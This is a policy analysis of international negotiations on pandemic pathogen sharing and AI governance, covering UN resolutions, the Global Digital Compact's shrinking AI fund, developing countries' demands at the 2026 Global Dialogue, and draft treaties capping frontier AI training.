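Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports that developed countries resisted making users sign such contracts. Citing Third World Network, it identifies the opposing bloc as the European Union, Norway, Switzerland, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, called the demand a "transactional approach" that will not bring good results. Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, replied that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side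 has committed to (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma At Pandemic Talks*).

Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two models under discussion in July and finds legally binding contracts in both, so the EU's position is not simply a refusal. Under the Africa Group's model, countries keep control of samples and raw data, and users accept legal duties before they get access. The EU's model uses existing laboratories and databases, some of them open, and users' duties begin at a different point. The EU and other industrial countries argue that full duties from the first stage of research would burden small companies, slow down science and push users to get their data elsewhere.

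That last argument matters most for developing countries' bargaining power. Once a sequence is in an open database, a company can start designing a vaccine without signing anything. Pakistan's delegate answered in November that data available somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Companies and regulators may indeed want physical samples and clear legal rights, but each open route to the data makes a contract easier to avoid. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group in the same session, said that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of countries that provide the material.

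In May 2026, governments moved somewhat towards the developing countries' position by expressly instructing negotiators to prepare legally binding contracts with the WHO. Buder thinks this limits how far benefits can be left voluntary. The contents of the contracts were still in dispute.

The United States is not negotiating as a WHO member. It says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. American companies might still sign contracts voluntarily, since the annex does not yet define a participating manufacturer. If they did not, the 20 per cent would apply to a much smaller part of the world's vaccines. China belongs to the Group for Equity, even though its vaccine makers could owe a share.

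### Enforceable benefits and promises of goodwill

| Bargain | What a country can do if the benefit fails | Main states outside | Delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1968 | Protest or leave | India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | Technology partly; disarmament stalled |
| Seabed, 1982 terms | Rely on the Authority to enforce miners' contracts | Most industrial states | No |
| Seabed, 1994 terms | Ask the Authority to seek cooperation on technology | United States | No mining revenue yet |
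| Customs, 2013 | Postpone the duty | A few WTO members | Mostly |
| Pandemics, 2025 | Rely on the WHO to enforce companies' contracts, once they exist | Not yet open to anyone; United States outside the WHO | Not yet |

The seabed rules come closest to testing how the strength of a promise affects participation, because governments tried both a strong and a weak promise of technology in the same treaty. The strong promise attracted countries that would receive the technology but put off those that would supply it. Nearly all countries joined under the weak one, but it gave recipients little. Negotiators in the pandemic talks face a similar choice. Strict contracts in the annex may keep some producing countries out, while loose ones may lead countries with outbreaks to withhold their samples, as Indonesia did.

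The customs agreement avoided this choice because recipients could withhold the faster customs that donors wanted until the donors paid, so it didn't need a court to enforce payment. Indonesia used its samples in a similar way in 2007. A non-nuclear state has no comparable option under the NPT. It cannot withhold part of its promise not to build a bomb until the nuclear powers dismantle some of their warheads, and building a bomb in protest would endanger it more than them.

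The cost to the supplier matters as well. Customs software is cheap, and the Multilateral Fund began at about $53 million a year. A fifth of all vaccines in the first months of a pandemic would be worth far more to the governments giving them up, because their own citizens would be waiting for the same doses. Even a signed contract might not secure delivery, because a government can ban exports. The Pandemic Agreement calls only for emergency trade measures to be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary.

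## What developing countries asked for in UN texts on AI, 2024 and 2025

Governments have not begun to negotiate a global treaty that would limit frontier AI, so nobody knows exactly what developing countries would want in return for joining one. The best evidence is in four non-binding texts that the UN General Assembly adopted between March 2024 and August 2025. The G77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating group, also made its own requests while governments were drafting some of these texts.

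### Four texts adopted without a vote

| Text | Who led the drafting | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI for development | United States | 21 March 2024 |
| Resolution 78/311, on AI capacity-building | China | 1 July 2024 |
| Global Digital Compact (GDC), with a chapter on AI | Sweden and Zambia | 22 September 2024 |
| Resolution 79/325, on a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue | Costa Rica and Spain | 26 August 2025 |

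The American draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), began with 55 sponsors, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa but not China or India. By the day of adoption, more than 120 states supported it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China's draft had over 140 co-sponsors, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 countries must have backed both drafts, and developing countries evidently did not have to choose between them.

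The Assembly can instruct the UN's own staff but can only make recommendations to governments. When it "establishes" a body or "requests" a report from the Secretary-General in these texts, the body is normally set up or the report written. States can legally ignore the Assembly when it "encourages", "calls upon" or "urges" them to do something.

In China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the UN General Assembly "resolves" to bridge the AI divide between countries. But it only "encourages" better-off countries to share technology and training, and it "requests" only a report. In the American resolution, the Assembly "calls upon" states to help developing countries with technology, training and finance. The only thing it "urges" them to do is share best practices on managing data.

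### The American and Chinese resolutions

Both resolutions call for help for developing countries, but the American one has much more on safeguards. It encourages governments to promote testing before AI systems go into use, channels for reporting incidents, and labels on AI-generated content. China's resolution leaves most of this out and concentrates on training courses, policy exchanges, joint research laboratories and AI centres. It also states that countries "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI.

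China's resolution also asks for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese diplomats could cite this phrase against those controls. But the American resolution contains nearly the same words, and neither text mentions chips or export controls, so each government could accept the phrase and interpret it in its own way.

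The Chinese resolution requests help from developed countries and from "those developing countries in a position to do so". This lets China offer training and technology as a donor while still counting as a developing country. It also distinguishes donors from recipients less strictly than the climate convention, which listed the countries that had to pay.

### What the G77 and China wanted from the Global Digital Compact

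The Compact is the best source on what developing countries gained and lost, because several drafts are public. The G77 set out its position in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), which a Ugandan diplomat delivered on 12 February, before the first draft appeared. He complained that the chairs' summary of earlier discussions had left out technology transfer from developed to developing countries, which the group had raised repeatedly.

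The group asked for technology transfer "on favorable terms" and for an international framework giving developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies. It wanted an end to technological monopoly and to unilateral economic, financial or trade measures, which include sanctions and, on most readings, export controls. It also wanted all countries to participate fully and equally in AI governance decisions, and asked that the Compact reaffirm each state's right to govern the digital sphere within its borders.

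The analyst Surasky (2024) thought the G77's positions on digital policy were too vague to act on, and blamed the group's diversity and weak institutions. The February statement partly supports his view. In it, the G77 asked for a technology framework without suggesting who would supply the technology, who would pay or how much access would be enough. But a group of more than 130 countries would have had trouble agreeing on those details, and the talks had barely started.

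### How the AI fund shrank from draft to draft

Money was where the drafts changed most:

| Version of the Compact | Request to the Secretary-General | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, April 2024 | Establish a global AI fund | $100 million target |
| First revision, May 2024 | Establish the fund | $100 million to start |
| Second revision, June 2024 | Establish the fund | None given |
| Final text, September 2024 | Develop options for voluntary financing | None given |

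Under the first draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, the fund would open in 2025 and pay for data sets, training and computing. The computing was for running existing models on local data, not for training new frontier models. Contributions were voluntary from the beginning, even in the strongest version.

The May revision kept the fund. The G77 said the chairs had tried to include several of its main points, but it reserved judgement until it had examined the text more closely. The June revision, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), kept the fund but no longer gave a sum. It also added a sentence saying that closing digital divides "will require adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". In UN language, means of implementation are mostly money and technology. The final version, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, omits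 that sentence but keeps the ones on either side almost unchanged.

The final text mentions a fund only as a recommendation for the Secretary-General to take into account. The recommendation came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts he had appointed. Governments had first asked him to create a fund, but ended up asking him only to set out the options. The drafts do not show which governments insisted on this change, though potential donors had the clearest reason to.

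### Technology transfer and benefit-sharing

The first draft used three phrases about technology transfer, and governments changed all of them by June:

| First draft | June draft |
|---|---|
| "voluntary transfer" of technology "on mutually agreed terms" | transfer "on mutually agreed terms" |
| digital access includes "technology transfers" | the same, "on mutually agreed terms" |
| promote "technology transfer initiatives" | the same, "on mutually agreed terms" |

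After "voluntary" was removed, the qualification "mutually agreed terms" remained and now applied everywhere, which limits any gain for developing countries. It lets the owner of a technology refuse a transfer or set a price nobody can afford. Both 2024 resolutions use the same phrase, which is weaker than the "fair and most favourable conditions" that the Montreal Protocol's parties accepted in 1990.

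The first draft also called for "benefit-sharing" in AI, including through international partnerships. Digital Watch's copy of the AI chapter, as revised by May, refers to partnerships only on capacity-building. The difference could be large in a treaty, because benefit-sharing might entitle a country to some of the income from AI or to use of the most capable models, while capacity-building can consist of just a training course.

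Developing countries did gain something on access. The June draft added open AI models, open training data and affordable computing to what partnerships should provide. It also called for "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", which is fairly close to the group's complaint about monopoly. A poor country can run and adapt open models without a licence, but each company decides whether to publish its models and may keep the best ones closed.

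### Sanctions and freedom to regulate

The group did less well on unilateral measures. The June draft's chapters on AI and the digital economy contain a commitment to an open and "non-discriminatory digital environment", but no promise to refrain from such measures. In China's resolution, adopted five days later, the Assembly comes closer, noting "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development. This doesn't commit governments that use sanctions or export controls to anything, because they will say their own measures are lawful.

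Developing countries obtained freedom to regulate much more easily. In the American resolution, governments promote trustworthy AI "while implementing their distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". China's resolution repeatedly refers to developing countries' own needs, policies and priorities. The June draft of the Compact takes account of different national realities and levels of development. Other countries give up nothing by accepting these phrases, at least as long as there is no common rule that national policy could conflict with.

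In the last stage of the talks, the chairs put the text under a silence procedure, in which a draft stands unless a government objects by a deadline. More than ten states objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. At the summit, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future, the larger agreement to which the Compact is annexed. The amendment, sponsored by Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria, would have barred the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

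The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7. Most developing countries had asked for freedom to regulate, but they evidently did not want to risk the whole agreement to have that freedom stated more strongly. Alison Gillwald of the think tank Research ICT Africa believed some of the compromises had weakened the Compact, according to the South African news site TechCentral.

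### Seats on the Panel and in the Dialogue

Developing countries did best on representation. The Compact committed governments to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Talks on the details began in New York in January 2025, and the G77 opened by asking negotiators to keep the digital divide in mind. The talks produced resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

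The resolution establishes an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them, considering geography, gender and level of technological development. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. No more than two members may share a nationality, so the United States and China can hold at most four of the 40 seats between them, although their companies train most of the leading models.

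The Assembly also "decides" to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. It too has one co-chair from each group of countries. This was better for developing countries than the May 2024 draft of the Compact, which proposed a contact group of officials responsible for AI safety, because many poorer countries had no such officials.

However, the Panel lost some of its safety role during the negotiations. The first draft of the Compact called for a report every six months and early warnings when necessary. The resolution requires one annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and does not mention early warnings. The Panel can therefore describe a danger from frontier models but should not tell governments to limit those models. Neither body may deal with military AI, an exclusion that negotiators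 made explicit in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

The resolution provides no new money either. The Secretary-General must support both bodies "within existing resources", and the Assembly "encourages" states, companies and foundations to pay for developing countries' delegates to travel. Small countries have the same right to attend as large ones, but they may depend on donors to send delegates.

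The resolution does not start treaty negotiations. The nearest step is for the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Their results will inform a review of the Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

### Seven kinds of request

Most of what developing countries asked for fits into seven groups:

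| Request | What the texts offer | Strength of the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Help with high-performance computing; affordable access | Encouragement, with no amount |
| Data | Data sets that reflect local languages and needs | Encouragement |
| Skills | Courses, exchanges, joint laboratories | Encouragement |
| Money | A report on voluntary financing | The report was a firm request; the money is optional |
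| Technology | Transfer on mutually agreed terms | The owner can refuse |
| A seat in decisions | Shared chairs and a balanced Panel | Decided |
| Freedom to regulate | Respect for national policies and priorities | Accepted, but untested by any common rule |

The firmest results are in the last two rows of the table, and they required very little of the frontier AI states. The results on resources are weaker, and later texts did not improve the terms. Global Issues' *At UN, nations pledge people-first digital future, tighter AI safeguards* (2025) reports that a UN review of digital policy in December 2025 again encouraged partnerships on AI capacity-building for developing countries.

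All seven requests are for more access to AI or more say over it, which governments could hope to get without accepting any restriction. The requests are therefore only a partial guide to what would bring countries into a treaty that limits AI. A government that was content with training courses in a voluntary text might ask for much more if a treaty required it to give up the chance to build frontier models.

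### No limit on frontier models, and no CBDR

The two 2024 resolutions, resolution 79/325 and the AI chapters in the Compact's public drafts do not ask any country to limit frontier models. The closest provision is a paragraph of the American resolution that calls on states to refrain from or cease using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that "pose undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights". This could cover a system that police use to single out an ethnic minority. But the paragraph deals with how people use AI systems, so a company could train a model of any size without going against it.

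None of these texts mentions common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) either, although developing countries have defended the principle in climate talks for over thirty years. One likely reason is that CBDR divides obligations among states, and these texts impose hardly any. The argument from historical responsibility is also less useful for AI than for climate, because it is much harder to say what damage the frontier AI states have done to others and how much they owe for it.

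The omission could suit both sides. Developed countries avoid a phrase that might lead to demands for compensation, and China avoids a discussion of whether a country that trains frontier models should count as a developing one. But developing countries would probably bring the principle back if anyone proposed a limit. The "equal opportunities" sentence in China's resolution already gives them an argument against a rule that lets those now ahead keep their models and stops others from catching up.

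### The Secretary-General's five tiers

The report that the Compact had requested came out in July 2025. In the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), António Guterres sorts countries by what they can do with AI, not by income or by whether they call themselves developing:

| Tier | Name | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
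| 0 | AI nascent | Unreliable electricity and internet, few experts, usually no national AI strategy |
| 1 | AI experimenters | Basic computing in universities or ministries; pilot projects in health or farming |
| 2 | AI ready | National data centres, growing start-ups, a strategy in use |
| 3 | AI-enabled | AI in wide use across government and business, with advanced cloud computing |
| 4 | AI developers | Companies or institutes that train large models on substantial domestic computing |

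For a country in tier 0, the aim is a "minimum irreducible" capacity, the least it needs to begin using AI for itself. This consists of some computing, data and skills, reusable existing models, a national strategy and links with other countries. With these, a health ministry could adapt an open model to a local language and test it in a few clinics, and officials would know enough to regulate the result. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

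A country can move between the tiers as its situation changes, just as it could cross the Montreal Protocol's threshold. But the tiers are defined only by descriptions, so countries could disagree about what counts as "mid-scale" computing, for instance, whereas anyone could check the Protocol's 0.3-kilogram rule. The tiers seem adequate for planning aid, but a treaty that used them to assign countries' duties would need measurable boundaries.

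Guterres advises tier 3 countries that want to advance to invest in frontier research and build the capacity to train large models. A treaty that capped frontier training would rule out at least part of this, so a country following his advice would have a direct reason to object.

### A fund of $1 billion to $3 billion

Guterres estimates that a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. He expects most of the countries that need it to be least developed, landlocked or small island states. The UN counts 92 members in these three categories, which he calls vulnerable. With $2 billion over three years, an equal share for each would be:

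$2,000,000,000 ÷ 3 years ÷ 92 countries = about $7.2 million a year

Each country would get about $2.7 million a year at the low end of the range, $1 billion over four years, and about $16 million a year at the high end, $3 billion over two years. The actual shares would be larger, because the fund would start with only some of the 92 countries. The 92 include Singapore, because the UN lists it as a small island developing state, although it needs little help to start using AI.

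About $7 million a year could pay for a national AI centre, a modest computing cluster and training for officials. Guterres expects this minimum to cost roughly the same in every country at first. That would be about five cents a year per person in Ethiopia and around $700 in Tuvalu. The money would not cover training a frontier model, which is not the fund's purpose.

$2 billion over three years would be about twice the Multilateral Fund's largest three-year budget. But that fund pays countries to meet limits they have accepted. The AI fund would release money as countries reached milestones in building their capacity, without requiring them to join a treaty or give anything up. So it is development aid and not a side payment, though a later treaty could make membership a condition.

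The fund would also leave out India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, which are not among the 92. Their decisions might be among the most important to a treaty because, of the developing countries without frontier developers today, large ones like these seem the most likely to have them later. Guterres suggests that countries in higher tiers should rely more on development banks and private investors.

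The AI fund's steering committee would include donors, UN agencies, representatives of recipient countries and others. Unlike in the Multilateral Fund, recipients would not be guaranteed half of the votes.

### Where the money would come from

Guterres relies on voluntary payments from governments and foundations, and suggests that large technology platforms could also donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower rate.

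He cites Unitaid, a global health agency that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 from a charge on airline tickets. The comparison is rather generous, because France and some other countries made the charge compulsory. An airline could not opt out to undercut its rivals, whereas a technology company could leave a donation scheme at any time.

Another option is to borrow against future aid. Donors to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, made legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds against them so that Gavi could spend the money early. An AI fund could do the same only if governments first signed pledges they could not easily withdraw, a larger commitment than any in the four UN texts. Guterres also suggests that creditors could cancel debts if the debtor country spent an equivalent amount on AI.

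He was cautious about money that others had already announced. An African summit had resolved in early 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but several such announcements did not make clear who would pay. Even if the African fund reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from any of the recent initiatives.

The Global Fund for AI does not seem to have progressed much since the report. In June 2026, the UN's progress tracker for the Compact, *Objective 5.9*, listed only one milestone for this commitment, the submission of the Secretary-General's report, and marked it as completed. It showed no decision to create the fund and no pledges. This is weak evidence that no donor has come forward, since the tracker follows what the Compact called for, which was only a report. The G77 welcomed the report in January 2026 and was still asking for adequate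 financing and technology transfer.

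## What developing countries said at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, 2026

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly had created in August 2025, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Developing countries mostly repeated their earlier requests for money, skills, computing and technology. A few also asked for binding rules.

### The meeting in Geneva

The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss international cooperation and share best practices so that AI helps development and narrows digital divides. Governments did not go to Geneva to negotiate a treaty.

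Delegations from 163 countries attended the dialogue, along with over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a figure of more than 170 countries. On either count, most of the UN's 193 members took part. The United States sent a White House science adviser, who emphasized adoption and economic growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

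Each country had three minutes to speak and each group had five. The organizers switched off the microphone when the time was up. The G77's speaker ran out of time partway through the last of the group's four requests.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
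- Gaps in computing, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop and govern AI, so they need sustained investment.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work together.

This was the co-chairs' summary, and governments did not have to approve it. Almost any government could accept all four points without changing what it does. The second point is close to what developing countries wanted, but it doesn't specify who should invest or how much.

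### Three statements by the G77 and China

The G77 and China made joint statements in January and April, during preparations in New York, and in July in Geneva:

| Subject | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | "Adequate financing" | Funding mechanisms, including the Global Fund for AI | Voluntary financing, with no fund named |
| Technology transfer | Mainly from developed to developing countries | Not mentioned | Requested, with no direction given |
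| Unilateral coercive measures | Not mentioned | A topic for discussion | Not mentioned |
| Company accountability | Not mentioned | A topic for discussion | Accountability as a general principle |
| Limits on frontier models | None | None | None |
| CBDR | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The July statement called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The G77 asked for permanent capacity-building that would support universities, research centres and regulators as well as training courses. It also wanted voluntary financing, a Dialogue that helps countries find partners and expertise, and better coordination among UN bodies.

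In April the G77 responded to a draft programme by listing topics it thought the co-chairs had neglected. These included the energy, water and minerals that data centres use, and AI's effect on jobs. The group also wanted to discuss how unilateral coercive measures, the UN's term for sanctions, affect developing countries' ability to build AI.

None of the statements mentions common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). The G77 came closest in January, when it asked for technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries". In July it instead mentioned technology transfer alongside cooperation among developing countries. China now supplies AI technology to other developing countries, which may be one reason for the change, but the statements don't explain it.

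In the July statement, the group also called transparency, human oversight and safeguards essential, but added that such principles must come with "concrete support to ensure that all countries can implement them". The group seems open to some common duties if help comes with them. The Montreal Protocol's London Amendment and the WTO's customs agreement similarly linked duties to aid. But the group was discussing principles for every country to apply at home, not a limit that would mainly constrain the United States and China.

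The group also wants its members to be able to develop AI as well as use it. A limit on frontier training could restrict development by the larger members.

### What the consultation ranking shows

Before the meeting, the organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers, civil society and others. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

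The ranking can't show that governments care less about safety. Respondents used the consultation form, which OECD (2026) reproduced in its reply, to say which themes in resolution 79/325 were priorities for urgent action. Those themes include safe and secure systems but not a limit on frontier models, so governments could support or reject such a limit without affecting the ranking.

A theme can also rank first by a small margin. For example, if 100 governments each picked one theme, and 40 picked capacity-building, 35 safety and 25 something else, capacity-building would rank first even though 60 governments preferred another theme. If they could pick several, many of the 40 might have picked safety too. ITU's announcement doesn't give the number of governments that replied or a separate ranking for developing countries. The other groups' preference for safety comes from people and organizations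 that chose to respond, who may not be typical.

The two priorities, capacity-building and safety, also overlap. A government that can't test an AI system or hire people who understand it will struggle to enforce a safety rule. In Geneva, Cambodia asked for help training regulators, information about new AI capabilities and joint monitoring of incidents. All three requests could count as either priority.

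The ranking shows what governments as a group wanted the UN to address first, and an AI treaty that offered them only safety would not address that priority.

### The New Delhi summit, February 2026

India had already hosted a much larger meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February. It was part of a series that Britain began in 2023 with the AI Safety Summit, and was the first held in a developing country. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, reports that more than half a million people attended and that 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration by March.

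The declaration promotes access to AI resources, training, open-source systems and energy-efficient infrastructure while respecting national sovereignty, but it sets no binding targets. Frontier AI companies and Indian developers made two separate commitments, to improve understanding of how people use AI and to strengthen tests of how well systems work across languages and cultures, but neither commitment restricts what a company may train.

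António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, used the occasion to call for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, the top of the range he gave in 2025. Within weeks, nearly half the world's governments had signed a text centred on access to AI. But the text committed them to very little, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept a treaty that set limits.

### Large economies, data-centre hosts and countries with little computing

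The G77's joint statements cover countries with very different stakes in AI. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sort developing countries by what they can do with AI and what they want from its governance:

| Type | Main examples | What they tend to want |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | AI that serves development goals |
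| Rule-balancing | ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | Safety and compliance rules, often adopted from elsewhere |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | Control over their own technology and rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | A voice through regional and UN bodies |

China is not among the examples. Cai and Guan group it with the United States and the EU as a technologically advanced power.

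Africa's shortage of computing power is probably real, but their count of data centres, about 260 in Africa and 4,438 in the United States, is less useful because it treats a small server building and a giant AI campus alike. The same count gives China only 369, fewer than Germany, although the UN's Scientific Panel found that China has about 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and the United States about 75 per cent, according to Tanner and colleagues.

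National speeches in Geneva showed similar differences. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first morning and not an official record, Saudi Arabia's minister complained that two countries hold 90 per cent of computing power. He said his country planned to reach 6 gigawatts of capacity, while the world would need more than 80. The United Arab Emirates described itself as a leading AI developer and said it was investing in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America.

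Lesotho, which endorsed the G77 statement, had more basic concerns. It asked for skilled officials, open software and help organizing scattered public records so that AI systems could use them. It also wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors. Kenya asked for affordable computing and data in African languages. It warned that poorer countries could end up "bearing risks and harms they did not create", which is close to the argument for CBDR, though Kenya did not use the term.

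A compute threshold would affect these countries unequally. If it limited how much hardware could be in one place, it could constrain a Saudi data centre even if no Saudi company ever trained a frontier model. India and Brazil might lose an option they hope to use. Lesotho would probably be unaffected for a long time, and even modest help could make joining worthwhile.

Developing countries are also choosing different partners. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, in June 2026, while 29 countries signed the agreement to set up an AI organization proposed by China. Cai and Guan doubt that developing countries will soon form a single bloc in AI governance, and expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as cheaper computing, open models and data in local languages. The speeches mostly support this,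 since governments that disagreed about regulation often made the same requests for open models and skills. But this cooperation is about sharing the benefits of AI, and doesn't show what countries would do about limits on it.

### Governments that asked for binding rules

At least two developing countries went further than the G77. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, called voluntary principles important but "not enough". He wanted enforceable national and supranational rules, with audits, remedies and clear responsibilities. He also said AI systems should not determine their own growth outside human authority. Algeria called for a "just, responsible global agreement" and argued that principles were not enough without mechanisms or measurable progress.

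Both countries asked for binding rules, but neither proposed a cap on frontier training. Dlamini's remark about AI systems controlling their own growth comes closest, but a government could act on it by requiring human supervision without limiting model size. Algeria did not specify what its global agreement should contain.

Support for binding rules did not depend simply on whether a country was rich or poor. Luxembourg's prime minister said governments should be ready to adopt binding international rules where voluntary ones fell short, and gave military AI as his main example. El Salvador's vice-president said the challenge was not to slow technological progress. Cambodia wanted governance to enable AI's potential, "not constrain it", but accepted that rules should become stricter as risks increased.

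Speaking for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building, Zambia claimed that all countries have an "equal right to design, develop, deploy, and use AI", which may be more of an obstacle to limits on frontier models. China's minister also spoke of an equal right to develop AI. This is firmer than the "equal opportunities" in China's 2024 resolution, and it strengthens the case against a treaty that would lock in the current lead. A cap that applied equally to everyone would fit an equal right better. The group also asked for a common framework for AI safety cooperation, with shared tools and testing data.

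Guterres made the most direct call for rules on frontier AI, asking for "common baselines for frontier systems" and shared methods of verifying their risks. He also asked for red lines, meaning things AI must never do, such as stripping people of their dignity. He wanted humans to make the final decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. However, he spoke for the UN, and no government was bound to agree with him.

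### CBDR and red lines in civil society's demands

Several civil society groups made requests that the G77 had not. In May, the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) called for CBDR to become a "ground norm" of international AI governance. The Global South Alliance's submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), asked governments to agree on definitions of red lines for unacceptable uses.

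The two networks set out their case more fully in CIPESA's *Joint Statement* (2026). They argue that poorer countries provide badly paid data work, minerals, land, energy and water for AI, while companies elsewhere collect the profits. It is difficult to say what harm the frontier AI states have done, and this argument offers one answer. But it would be hard to calculate how much each country owes on this basis, because mining and trade rules affected poorer countries long before modern AI.

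The networks use CBDR mainly to argue for funding. They want global commitments to fund locally led AI infrastructure and models in poorer countries, and separately propose a public computing facility. They also want a moratorium on the sale and use of systems that pose a high risk to human rights, including remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. The moratorium would apply to rich and poor governments alike, but would not directly stop a company in California or Beijing from training a larger general-purpose model.

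The South Centre also went further than the G77 on technology. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) proposes that governments mandate technology transfer, treat training data as a sovereign resource and share the benefits of AI. India demanded compulsory transfer in the ozone talks and failed to get it, and AI companies would have at least as much reason to resist. The South Centre also asks for "policy space", so it wants firm duties for technology suppliers and considerable freedom for recipients.

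The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* found that these groups had few opportunities to engage directly with governments in Geneva, and that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented.

### After Geneva, July to October 2026

Experts convened by the Brookings Institution on 23 July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in the autumn unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. One suggestion was that the two countries respond jointly to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

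On 16 October the Assembly's president appointed the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis to co-chair the next Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The appointments followed the existing resolution and did not open treaty negotiations.

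## Proposals to limit frontier AI and share its benefits

Researchers have drafted several versions of a treaty to limit frontier AI. These drafts tend to describe the limits in much more detail than the sharing of AI's benefits.

### A ban on the largest training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published the most detailed draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty article by article. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues believe that building it with present methods could lead to human extinction, so their treaty would halt progress towards it, potentially for decades.

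The same rules apply to every party, rich or poor, with no grace period:

| Size of training run, in arithmetic operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

Companies could keep running the models they already have, but could retrain them only up to 10^23 operations. Within 120 days, each party would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each party would also have to stop research that advances towards superintelligence.

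The United States and China would run the treaty through a two-member Executive Council, which could admit more members later. Each of the two countries would have a veto, and together they would pay the regular budget. The Council could invite other parties to join its debates without a vote.

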